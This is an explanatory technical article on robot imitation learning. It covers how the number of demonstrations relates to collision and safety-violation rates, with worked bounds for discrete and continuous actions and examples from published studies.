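# Demonstration data and safety failures in robot imitation learning

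## What is imitation learning, and what counts as a safety failure?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a robot to copy an expert. Engineers record a person or an existing controller doing a task, then fit a function that reproduces the expert's actions. They don't have to write a formula for good behaviour, which is hard for some tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Researchers have applied imitation learning to cars, drones, taxiing aircraft and robot arms. A robot trained this way may crash even if the expert it copies never hit anything.

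A simple example from *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the vocabulary. A simulated wheeled robot must cross a floor to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading. It rolls at a constant 1 metre per second, so the only choice is how fast it turns, up to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second either way. The expert is a controller that plans ahead and minimises a combination of distance to the goal, overlap with obstacles and control effort.

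One recorded run of this expert is a demonstration: a list of pairs, each holding a state and the action the expert took in it. The number of decision steps in a run is the horizon, T. The policy is the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does, here a small neural network that takes in the three numbers and outputs a turning rate. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning. For a policy π that assigns probabilities to actions, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, write the quantity that training minimises as

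−(1/n) Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all n recorded pairs of state s and action a. The value is low when the policy gives high probability to what the expert actually did. For a network that outputs a single turning rate, the squared difference from the expert's turning rate can do the same job. A test run of the trained policy is a rollout. Ciftci and colleagues ran theirs from 100 randomly chosen starting states and counted the collisions.

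### Why a low prediction error does not establish safe driving

The standard way to check a supervised model is to train it on part of the data and measure its error on the rest. A network that predicts the expert's turning rate almost perfectly on demonstrations it wasn't trained on seems to have learned to drive.

The held-out demonstrations contain only states that the expert reached. In a rollout, the network steers instead. Suppose it turns slightly late at the first obstacle. The robot is now ten centimetres closer to that obstacle than the expert ever came, and the network has to choose an action without a similar recorded example. That action may well be worse, which would take the robot further from the recorded paths. This difference between the states the expert visited and the states the robot visits under the network's control is called covariate shift.

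Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) describe the mismatch using two averages in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ℓ(s, π) be the error of policy π in state s. Behavior cloning minimises the average of ℓ over the states the expert visits, but the robot's performance depends on the average of ℓ over the states π itself visits, which change with π. This violates the usual assumption in statistical learning theory that training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

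*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) describes a network trained to steer a converted van on about five minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau pointed out that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. He therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and corrected the steering to match.

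*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out error with the results of 930 rollouts of a low-cost arm that picks up a ball. The kind of policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. In 96% of its rollouts the arm never left its rest position, a failure that held-out demonstrations cannot contain because the demonstrator always moved. The ranking by held-out error is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored different policies over different stretches of future motion. But the only two policies scored over the same stretch had almost equal held-out errors at 200 demonstrations, and one succeeded in 38% of rollouts while the other succeeded in 73%. Nearly all of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never started. When the arm did start, held-out error predicted the less successful policy's results well. Held-out error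 therefore gives some information about what a policy has learned, but it does not reflect failures that are absent from the demonstrations.

Those results concern success, but driving research shows a similar gap for collisions. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared planners on an open-loop benchmark, where the plan never changes what the camera sees next, and in a closed-loop simulator, where it does. A planner called DrivoR had the best open-loop score, 93.7, but in closed loop it scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes, 142 of them because it left the road or caused a collision. Gao and colleagues' own policy scored 88.5 in open loop and had about 35 zeros in closed loop. Their policy had trained in that simulator, on other scenes, so the comparison is a poor guide to which design is better, but it does show that a planner with a high open-loop score can still fail often in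 closed loop. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), a planner trained on generated dangerous scenes did worse than the original planner in open loop, deviating more from the reference trajectories, but its collision rate was 28.2%, compared with the original's 52.7%.

### Where the errors come from, and which of them more data can cure

Covariate shift explains how an error spreads, but not why the policy's action first differs from the expert's. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) attribute this initial difference to finite samples, imperfect optimisation (training that stops short of the best available policy) and misspecification, meaning that no policy the learner can represent equals the expert's. Better training addresses imperfect optimisation. For a question about data, it helps to divide misspecification into cases where the model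 is too weak and cases where the observations omit information the policy needs.

A small set of demonstrations can miss states the robot will reach. If all ten demonstrations pass to the left of an obstacle, the network has no examples of what to do when the robot starts on the right. More demonstrations fix this only if they cover the missing states, so a hundred more runs along the same left-hand path would add very little.

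A model can also be too weak for the task. If the engineers replaced the network with a weighted sum of the two coordinates and the heading, no choice of the three weights would reproduce how the expert swerves left around one obstacle and right around the next. A million demonstrations would determine the best weights precisely but would not reduce the error. A richer model would, although the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that an excessively complex one overfits, so the right model size depends on how much data there is.

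Another problem is that the robot's observations may not determine the expert's action. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a human driver who can read hand gestures at an intersection when the car's perception system cannot. Suppose someone moves an obstacle on the robot's floor between runs. The expert knows where it is, but the network receives only the robot's own position and heading. The same input is then paired with a left turn in one demonstration and a right turn in another. A network trained on squared error learns to output the average of the two, which is straight ahead. More recordings of the same kind do not help, because they all lack the obstacle's position. The robot needs another sensor, or in some tasks a memory of what it observed earlier.

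In practice it can be hard to tell which of these is at work. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car whose policy receives its own previous action as an input. In the recordings, braking nearly always follows braking, so copying the last action predicts the expert very well. On the road, one mistaken touch of the brake then leads to another, and the car keeps braking. In the tests they examined, Spencer and colleagues blame such failures on limited data or a limited model, not on causal confusion, in which the network picks up the wrong cause of the expert's action, as some researchers had suggested. The learner in those tests could observe every relevant variable, so unlimited data covering all states would have been enough for behavior cloning. They accept that an unobserved cause would spoil performance even with infinite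 data.

That argument depends heavily on the condition about covering all states. Spencer and colleagues hold that when the model cannot match the expert and the policy reaches states the expert never visits, larger errors over a run are inevitable unless someone asks the expert what to do in those states. More demonstrations of the usual sort would not provide that information.

### Safety violation and task failure

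The failure set is the set of states that count as unsafe. For the wheeled robot, this is the space the obstacles occupy, and for a taxiing aircraft, it is everything off the runway. Ciftci and colleagues describe the failure set with a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the robot, l(x) could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. A safety violation occurs if l(x) is zero or less at any point during the run.

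Task failure means only that the run did not achieve its goal. The two can come apart in both directions:

| | Stays out of the failure set | Enters the failure set |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaches the goal** | Drives around the obstacles and arrives | Scrapes an obstacle and still arrives |
| **Does not reach the goal** | Circles on open floor or, if it has a brake, stops short | Hits an obstacle and gets stuck |

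A success rate counts the top row and a violation rate counts the right-hand column. Neither can be worked out from the other. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a real robot completed its task in 61.1% of 18 runs with a runtime safety shield and in 61.1% without it. Collisions went from none to 27.8%, which is 5 runs in 18. (A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the test runs by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole test; for 5 collisions in 18 runs it extends from roughly 13% to 51%.)

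Unsafe success is common in simulated manipulation too. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) monitored contact forces, the tilt of carried objects, slipping grasps and similar signals on two existing benchmarks. Fifteen policies succeeded at tabletop tasks more than 90% of the time, and 18 to 28% of their rollouts were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful rollouts broke at least one safety rule. These percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. Pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, though it is much less serious than injuring someone. The denominator also matters. In *SafeStage* (2026), unsafe successes made up 23.9% of all rollouts and 70.8% of the successful ones.

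A low violation rate can also mislead, since a robot that does nothing rarely hits anything. Gao and colleagues left one driving model out of their ranking on a closed-loop benchmark because it often stalled, which inflated its collision-avoidance score. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by dividing violations by the number of times one could have happened, such as each time the robot grasps an object. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions, off-road driving and progress towards the goal separately, which at least makes a stalled car visible.

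### What "amount of data" can mean

Cowling's smallest training set consists of 12 demonstrations from one environment, which amount to 6,139 state-action pairs, or about three and a half minutes of recording. These four measures of size are not interchangeable, because each can increase while another stays the same.

Counting pairs makes a dataset look largest. At 30 frames per second, neighbouring pairs are nearly identical, so 6,139 of them hold much less information than 6,139 independent examples would. Some pairs also make a policy worse. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the start of each demonstration, which reduced the number of pairs but not the number of demonstrations, one type of policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

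Driving researchers often count scenes or hours. Jeon and colleagues kept roughly 90,000 scenes from the dataset they used, each 9 seconds long and sampled ten times a second, for a total of about 225 hours. Most driving data of this kind shows cars going straight in ordinary traffic, so the hours are a poor measure of how often anything dangerous happened.

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) counted environments, objects and demonstrations per object separately. To train a policy that works in new places with new objects, they advise collecting demonstrations in as many different environments as possible, with a single object in each. For a robot that will only ever cross one floor, demonstrations from other buildings may be much less useful than demonstrations from unusual starting points on that floor.

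### The claim to examine

Ciftci and colleagues claim that scarce data makes learning errors more likely, and that these errors in turn make safety violations more likely. The first claim is fairly easy to support, at least for states like those in the demonstrations. Cowling found that going from 12 to 200 demonstrations lowered held-out action error by 31 to 40%, depending on the policy.

The link between error and safety violations is much looser. A late turn delays the wheeled robot slightly on open floor, but beside a long wall it can make a collision unavoidable. The robot drives at 1 metre per second and turns at no more than 1 radian per second, so the tightest circle it can drive has a radius of 1 metre. Once it is half a metre from the wall and facing it, no later action can prevent a collision. The few decisions that lead there barely affect the average error over a whole dataset,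 but extra demonstrations make the robot safer only if they improve those decisions.

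## How does the chance of a violation depend on the number of demonstrations when actions are discrete?

Calculating how the violation rate depends on N, the number of demonstrations, has two parts. The first uses the rate of wrong actions at single steps to put an upper limit on the chance of a violation over a whole run. The second finds how quickly wrong actions become rarer as N grows. Both parts are simplest when the robot chooses from a short list of actions, because its choice either matches the expert's or doesn't. Suppose the wheeled robot can only turn fully left, go straight or turn fully right.

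### The first disagreement

Suppose also that the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, and that it never hits anything. If the expert and the trained policy start in the same state, with the same wheel slip and other chance events, then each time the policy picks the expert's action, both move to the same next state. Their runs therefore coincide until the policy first picks a different action. The robot can't collide before then, because the expert doesn't collide in its run.

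Let e be the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert in a state from the expert's own runs, averaged over the T steps. The chance of at least one disagreement in a run can't exceed the sum of the chances at the individual steps, a fact that mathematicians call the union bound. So

P(violation) ≤ P(at least one disagreement on an expert run) ≤ T·e.

At e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10%. If the expert collides in some fraction of runs, the bound rises by that fraction. The bound holds only if the test runs have, on average, the same length, starting positions and obstacles as the demonstrations.

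Covariate shift does not appear in this bound because the error e concerns states the expert visits. Held-out demonstrations measure this error directly, so a low held-out error does limit the violation rate. But the limit is T times the error, so even a small error can give a bound above 100%, which is uninformative. For example, if the expert changes action once every 50 steps, a policy that repeats its last action, like the braking car that Spencer and colleagues described, agrees with the expert 98% of the time. Its error is 2%, so the bound over 100 steps is 200%.

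T·e can also overstate how many runs contain a disagreement. In the example above, 9.5% of runs would contain at least one if disagreements at different steps were independent. If they came in bursts of ten consecutive steps, about 1% would, because the same number of wrong actions would fall in a tenth as many runs.

### Collisions counted once and harm that accumulates

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bounded a different quantity, the total cost of a run. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected sum of these costs when policy π is in control. In the form that Ross and colleagues give,

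J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T²·e.

Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* proves a similar bound in a way that shows where the extra T comes from. At most a fraction T·e of the expert's runs contain a disagreement. The proof multiplies this fraction by the most that a single run can lose, which is proportional to T because every step after the first mistake may be bad. If a run can lose at most 1, as when an engineer only records whether a collision happened, the same multiplication gives T·e.

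With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the T²·e bound is an average of 10 bad steps per run. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a more precise sum for a robot that makes errors independently and never recovers from the first one. The first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1) and results in T − t + 1 bad steps, including step t itself. The average is then about 4.9 bad steps per run. Roughly 90% of runs contain none, and the others contain about 51 on average.

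For a collision that wrecks the robot, the relevant bound is T·e. The quadratic bound matters when harm continues after the violation begins, such as when an arm presses on someone's hand for the rest of the run. An engineer can lower the quadratic bound without collecting more data. If a contact switch cuts the motors within five steps of the first touch, a run contains at most five steps of contact, and the average number of contact steps per run can't exceed 5·T·e, which is 0.5 in the example.

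### States that no demonstration visited

The number of demonstrations, N, matters through e, which falls as the dataset grows. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how e falls for tabular problems, in which the states form a finite list and the policy is a table with a separate entry for every state at every time step. Behavior cloning copies the expert's action wherever some demonstration visited that state at that step and, because the table does not generalise, fills the other entries arbitrarily. With a deterministic expert, e is therefore at most the probability that the expert's next run passes through some state at a step when none of the N demonstrations was in that state.

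Consider one state, which the expert visits at a given step with probability p. All N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. A common state adds almost nothing, because some demonstration almost certainly visited it. An extremely rare state also adds almost nothing, because the robot will hardly ever be there. The largest contribution, about 0.37/N, comes from states with a probability near 1/N. Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly looser figure 4/(9N). Adding up over |S| states gives

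e ≤ 4|S|/(9N) on average over datasets.

The chance of a violation is then at most 4|S|T/(9N), and the accumulated cost grows at most in proportion to |S|T²/N. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves both bounds.

A floor of 10 by 10 metres, divided into 25-centimetre squares with eight possible headings, has 12,800 states. Guaranteeing e ≤ 0.001 with the tabular bound takes about 5.7 million demonstrations. If the expert reaches only 500 of those states at any given step, the number drops to about 220,000, which is still far more than anyone would record for one floor. A neural network can need far fewer demonstrations because what it learns in one square usually carries over to the next, but the tabular bound does not account for this.

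An engineer has one particular dataset, which may be worse than average. Rajaraman and colleagues give a second bound that holds with a chosen probability. For the 12,800-state floor, 100 steps and 95% probability, this bound is about 45% higher than the bound on the average.

They then proved that no learner can improve on the order |S|T²/N in every tabular problem. Their proof uses a problem with a trap, which is a state that the robot can't leave. Any wrong action leads to the trap, while the right action moves the robot to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution, in which all but two of the states have probability 1/(N + 1). At any given step, the chance that none of the N demonstrations visits a particular one of these rare states is more than a third, and the learner can then only guess what the expert would do there. If the trap is a collision, the chance of a violation in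 this problem grows in proportion to |S|T/N until it approaches 1, so the factor T in the simple bound is necessary for some problems.

Ross and Bagnell had also given an example in which cost grows quadratically. It shows how high the cost of a policy with error e can be, but not how many demonstrations it takes to make e small. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning solves the example perfectly after a single demonstration.

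### Asking the expert for more

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that letting the learner choose the actions, and asking the expert what to do in each state it reaches, does not improve the worst case, even if the problem is that the demonstrations leave some states unvisited. In the trap problem, a learner that departs from the expert's action lands in the trap at once and learns nothing more in that run. It therefore learns the most by following the expert for the whole run, and N such runs are the same as N demonstrations.

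That problem is extreme, since no mistake in it is ever recoverable. Ross and colleagues have a bound that takes recovery into account:

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε.

Here ε is the policy's error in the states it visits itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a collision has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, u is the most that one wrong action can raise the chance of a collision. On open floor, the expert can correct a late turn, so the increase is close to zero. When the robot is about to come within half a metre of a wall it is facing, the increase may be 1. Because u is the maximum over all the states the policy visits, one such wall can make the bound as weak as T·ε. The average increase over the run may be much smaller, which is a reason to expect interactive methods such as DAgger to help on real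 robots even though they can't help in the trap problem.

A model of the robot's motion helps even in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for a learner that knows exactly how each action changes the state. The algorithm splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. In other states, it uses the motion model to choose actions so that, once the robot has left familiar states, it visits each state and takes each action about as often as the expert does in the second half. The extra cost then grows as |S|T^(3/2)/N, which at T = 100 is up to ten times smaller than without the model if the constants are similar. No algorithm can do better than |S|T/N in every problem.

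*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) reports that a later method reaches the optimal rate for large datasets without a known model, as long as the learner can try out actions in the environment. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot it can cause collisions.

### Bounds that do not grow with the horizon

In 2024, Foster and colleagues found conditions under which the bound on behavior cloning's extra cost does not depend on the horizon T. They studied behavior cloning with log loss, −log π(a | s). *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes their result for a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's own, a condition known as realizability. If the expert is deterministic and each step costs up to 1, the extra cost is at most of order T·log|Π|/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. *Learning Equilibria from Data* adds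 that the dependence on the horizon disappears if the rewards are sparse and the policy is stationary, meaning that it follows the same rule at every step.

A violation counted once per run fits these conditions well. The T in T·log|Π|/N reflects the largest total cost of a run, which is 1 for a single yes-or-no violation.

For deterministic candidates, a short argument gives this result. Treat a whole demonstration as one example, and let q be the fraction of the expert's runs on which a given candidate disagrees at least once. The candidate agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^N, which is at most exp(−qN). Adding up over the candidates, the chance that any candidate with q above log(|Π|/δ)/N agrees with them all is at most δ. Log-loss training picks a candidate that agrees with every demonstration, since the expert's policy is available and has zero loss. With probability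 at least 1 − δ, therefore,

P(violation) ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N.

A longer run gives a bad candidate more chances to go wrong, but it also gives each demonstration more chances to expose that candidate.

An engineer choosing among 1,000 candidate controllers needs 991 demonstrations for a 1% bound with 95% confidence, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 500. With a million candidates, the number rises only to 1,682. A small neural network with 10,000 16-bit weights has 2^160,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives about 11 million demonstrations. Trained networks often do well with far fewer, which suggests that counting settings greatly overstates how hard it is to choose a good one.

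This result is consistent with the tabular one. With |A| actions, a table with separate entries for every step allows |A|^(|S|T) policies. The logarithm of that number is T·|S|·log|A|, so the factor T reappears. If the table applies the same rule at every step, the logarithm is only |S|·log|A|. The tabular bound depends on the horizon because the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, so a demonstration of that state at step 3 gives no information about what to do there at step 30.

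Experts who sometimes vary their actions at random are harder to imitate exactly. For them, Foster and colleagues' bound on the extra cost is of order T·√(log|Π|/N), which means that cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. If the expert never violates safety, though, the faster rate still applies to violations. Foster and colleagues' analysis relies on the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's runs and the learner's,

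D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²,

where P and Q are the probabilities of a run under the expert and under the learned policy. Log-loss training makes D² fall in proportion to log|Π|/N. A run that ends in a collision has P = 0, so it adds exactly Q(run) to the sum. The total probability of all such runs is the learner's violation rate, which therefore can't exceed D². An expert who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right can be hard to match in proportions, but a learner that always goes left is just as safe.

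### When no candidate matches the expert

Realizability rules out misspecification, which Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider common in practice, partly because people and robots have different bodies. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises a bound for this case, which a special estimator achieves in place of log loss. Up to a constant, the extra cost is at most

min over Π of D(candidate, expert) + √(log(|Π|/δ)/N).

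The first term is the distance from the expert to the closest candidate, and it does not depend on N. Only the second term shrinks as N grows, and it shrinks at the slower rate.

Ordinary log-loss training can select a policy much further from the expert than the closest candidate. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves this with roughly the following construction. Policy A copies the expert except in a rare situation that arises in 0.1% of runs, where it gives each of the expert's actions a probability of only 1/W. Policy B copies the expert in that situation, but in another one about T·log W times as common, it gives the expert's whole sequence of actions a probability of 4/5. Log loss favors B, even though with T = 100 and W = 100, B departs from the expert in about 9% of runs and A in about 0.1%.

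B nevertheless has the lower log loss. In each rare run, A's loss is log W at each of the T steps, which outweighs B's small, frequent losses. More demonstrations only make the training procedure more certain to select B. If B's departures happen beside a wall, unlimited data leads to the more dangerous of the two policies. The construction is artificial and does not imply that typical robot datasets behave this way, but it shows that even unlimited data does not guarantee the safest available policy.

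Noise in the expert's answers can also reintroduce a dependence on the horizon T. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses learners that query a noisy expert during their own runs, and its main guarantee contains a term T·log|Π|/N. Under an additional technical condition, a different procedure removes the T, but the data it needs grows with |Π| instead of log|Π|. With 1,000 candidates, that factor is 1,000 instead of about 7, so the second procedure is only worthwhile for very small sets of candidates or very long runs.

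### What a 1% bound requires

Dividing a safety target by T gives the largest e that the simple bound T·e allows. A 1% bound over 500 steps requires e = 0.00002, or one wrong action in 50,000. Suppose 200 demonstrations have brought e down to 0.001. The table shows how many demonstrations each target would then take, depending on how fast e falls as demonstrations are added.

| Steps per run (T) | Target for T·e | Error needed (e) | Demonstrations if e falls as 1/N | Demonstrations if e falls as 1/√N |
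|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.001 | 200 | 200 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.0002 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 500 | 1% | 0.00002 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

How fast the error falls matters more than where it starts, and a real policy may not follow the 1/N column. Cowling's held-out error fell by less than half between 12 and 200 demonstrations, whereas a 1/N law would have cut it by 94%. The comparison is loose because Cowling measured the size of errors in an arm's movements, not how often the policy disagreed with the demonstrator, but it is still a reason not to assume the faster rate.

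These figures are all upper bounds. The actual violation rate may be far lower and may change differently as demonstrations are added. Suppose the policy with e = 0.001 collides in only 0.5% of its 100-step runs because nearly all its wrong actions happen on open floor. With 2,000 demonstrations, e might fall to 0.0001, which lowers the bound from 10% to 1%. But if the new data corrected only mistakes on open floor, the collision rate would still be 0.5%. A few demonstrations beside the wall could remove most of the collisions while barely changing e.

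The bounds also depend on the robot choosing from a short list of actions. If it can choose any turning rate, a trained network will almost never match the expert's exactly, so e is close to 1 and T·e is no longer a useful bound. Errors then have to be measured by their size, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the effect of small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

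## Why can small errors grow faster when a robot's actions are continuous?

When actions are continuous, collecting more demonstrations may not make the bound T·e useful again. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, illustrates this with a simple problem in which a learner must estimate an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1. The function's slope never exceeds 1, and the learner sees its exact values at N random points. The size of the learner's error can fall as 1/N, but in the worst case its chance of predicting a new value exactly is zero for every N. An engineer could round all turning rates to whole degrees per second so that the policy can match the expert again, but the robot would then carry a rounding error at every step, and these errors can also grow.

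With continuous actions, safety depends on how far the errors carry the robot and how much room it has. Let the deviation be the distance between the robot and the place where the expert would be at the same step, after the same start. If the expert always stays at least 10 cm from every obstacle, the robot can't collide while its deviation is below 10 cm. So

P(violation) ≤ P(largest deviation in the run ≥ safety margin).

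### A robot driving along a wall

Suppose the wheeled robot drives parallel to a wall with 10 cm to spare, and let x be its deviation towards the wall. To keep the example to one number, ignore the robot's heading. At each step the deviation is g times what it was before, plus a constant learning error d:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + d.

If x starts at 0, the deviation after t steps is d·(1 − g^t)/(1 − g), or t·d if g is exactly 1. The table applies this formula to a run of 50 steps. Its last two columns give the number of demonstrations needed, relative to the number needed at g = 0.9, if d falls as 1/N or as 1/√N.

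| g | Deviation after 50 steps | Largest d that keeps the deviation within 10 cm | Relative data, d falls as 1/N | Relative data, d falls as 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | just under 10d | 1 cm | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 50d | 2 mm | 5 | 25 |
| 1.1 | about 1,164d | about 0.09 mm | about 116 | about 13,500 |

At g = 0.9 the deviation never exceeds 10d, however long the robot drives, but at g = 1.1 it doubles about every seven steps, so better accuracy adds little distance. Cutting d to a tenth of its value lets the robot drive only 24 more steps before the deviation reaches the margin, and under the 1/√N law that cut takes a hundred times as many demonstrations.

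The value of g depends on how the policy reacts to being off course. Suppose a sideways deviation would stay the same if the policy ignored it. A policy that steers back by a tenth of the deviation at each step gives g = 0.9, and one that steers away by a tenth gives g = 1.1. Both policies act the same when the deviation is zero, so if every demonstration follows the same line, they fit the data equally well and have the same held-out error. They differ in slope, which is how much the policy's action changes as the robot moves away from the recorded path.

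### Incremental stability and the number of demonstrations

Control engineers call a system incrementally stable if two runs that start slightly apart, or receive slightly different actions, come back together. In the strongest common version, there are constants C and ρ, with ρ below 1, such that after t steps

deviation ≤ C·ρ^t·(initial deviation) + C·Σ ρ^(t−k)·(difference between the actions at step k),

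where the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to t. Old errors fade, so if the actions never differ by more than d and both runs start together, the deviation never exceeds C·d/(1 − ρ). The wall example with g = 0.9 has C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, which gives 10d again.

A robot is stable in open loop if it has this property when both runs follow a preset list of actions, and stable in closed loop if it has it when a policy chooses the actions based on the state.

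Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, worked out how the expert's closed-loop stability affects the number of demonstrations. They describe it with a number a, which is 1 if deviations shrink by at least a fixed proportion at every step and larger if they shrink more slowly. To keep the total action error over a run below ε, it is enough to have a number of demonstrations of order

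q·T^(2a(1 − 1/a²)) / ε^(2a),

where q is the effective number of parameters in the policy. For a = 1 this is q/ε², and the horizon drops out. For a = 2 it is q·T³/ε⁴, so doubling the length of the runs multiplies the bound by eight. One of their example systems with a = 2 behaves normally when it is far off course but corrects small deviations very slowly. With a step size of 0.3, a deviation of 1 shrinks by 15% per step and a deviation of 0.01 by only 0.3%.

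The guarantee requires the learned policy to be stable too, and Tu and colleagues enforce this during training. In their example of what can happen otherwise, a system doubles any displacement at each step, and the expert cancels the displacement in one step. Nearly all runs start displaced in one direction, but a fraction 1/N start displaced in another. In about 37% of datasets, none of the N demonstrations shows this rarer direction. A policy that never corrects displacements in that direction then fits the data perfectly, and its expected total error over a run of T steps grows in proportion to 2^T/N.

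The violation rate in that example does not grow exponentially. Only one run in N starts in the rare direction, and the policy copies the expert exactly in all the others, so at most 1/N of runs can end in a violation, however long the horizon. An exponential bound on total error can therefore come from a few runs with extremely large errors. For safety, it matters whether errors grow this way in ordinary runs.

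Tu and colleagues trained policies for a simulated Unitree Laikago, a four-legged robot, to replace the part of its controller that decides how hard the standing legs push on the ground. The robot had to walk sideways for 1,000 steps while random forces pushed it, and a run ended early if it was about to fall. Walking faster makes the robot less stable under the expert controller. With every training method they compared, the policies stayed upright longer at lower speeds. For behavior cloning, increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 60 reduced the action error at 0.2 metres per second but not at 0.3 or 0.4.

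Tu and colleagues also tested whether explicitly enforcing stability helps. In a simulated linear system, a stability constraint made a measurable difference only when the expert was nearly unstable and demonstrations were few. They concluded that with enough data, accurate policies tend to be stable without the constraint. That conclusion does not extend to plain behavior cloning in the same system, where a displacement can grow about 3.6-fold per step without control. Policies trained on 200 demonstrations typically started only a few units from the target, but after 25 steps their median distance from it was 504 units.

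### When a stable robot and a stable expert are not enough

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even under conditions that look favourable. In their setting, the robot's motion is smooth and predictable, and it is incrementally stable both in open loop and under the expert's control. The expert is also smooth and deterministic. The learner has N demonstrations but does not know the equations of motion, and it cannot try out actions or ask the expert for more demonstrations.

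Their main result concerns learners that produce what they call simple policies. A simple policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and adds the same kind of random noise, if any, in every state. For these learners, they construct a family of problems in which the action error on the expert's own states can be as low as N^(−r), where r can be any positive fraction. In at least one problem of the family, the expected extra cost of running the policy is nevertheless at least of order

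min(1.05^T · N^(−r), a cap).

The cap does not depend on T or N, but it is lower for policies allowed to react more sharply. With r = 1/2, making the runs 50 steps longer multiplies the number of demonstrations needed to hold this bound steady by 1.05^100, or about 130. A second theorem shows that the growth isn't confined to rare runs, because the probability of large costs stays above a fixed value as T and N grow. This makes the result more relevant to violation rates than the doubling example.

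The proof uses two robots that look identical in the demonstrations. Near the origin, each robot's state has two coordinates, x and y, and the demonstrations there show only states with x = 0. On that line, the robots move in the same way and their experts choose the same actions. Off the line, the experts' corrections have opposite signs. Suppose the learned policy copies the expert on the line and adds a correction a·x off it. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a on robot A and by a − 0.875 on robot B. These factors always differ by 2.375, so for any a, at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. On that robot, the deviation grows by at least 18.75% per step.

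Both robots would be safe without any control because each settles down on its own, but a policy that does nothing fails to imitate the expert. Copying the expert on the line cancels an interaction between the two coordinates that was keeping robot A stable. The policy then has to supply a correction that no demonstration shows.

The initial deviation comes from a separate region, where half of the runs start. There the expert's action brings the robot exactly to the origin. The learner can only estimate this action, so its robot lands slightly to one side, where x is not zero. The theorem holds even for infinitely long demonstrations, because the expert stays at the origin once it gets there, and the runs that start on the line only show the expert approaching the origin along that line.

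### Learners that escape the bound

Policies that aren't simple can avoid the exponential growth in this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues explain how, using a robot whose deviation is multiplied at each step by either 1.1 or −1.1, without the learner knowing which. (The value 1.1 is chosen here for illustration.) A correction with the right sign removes the deviation in one step, while one with the wrong sign multiplies its size by 2.2.

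- A policy that alternates between the two corrections is wrong at most once before it removes the deviation.
- A policy with a memory can work out the sign from what happened at the previous step.
- A policy that abruptly switches sign between nested ranges of distance also succeeds, because a wrong correction moves the robot into a range where the policy uses the other sign.
- A policy that picks a sign at random each time usually succeeds within a few steps.

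With the random policy, which escapes the bound, a robot that starts with a 1 mm deviation and a 10 cm margin collides only after six wrong guesses in a row. This happens in 1 run out of 64, or 1.6%. Halving the initial deviation raises the number of wrong guesses needed to seven and lowers the rate to 0.8%. More data would therefore keep lowering the violation rate, and longer runs wouldn't raise it. A smooth policy with a fixed reaction would eventually make one of the two robots collide unless the initial deviation was exactly zero.

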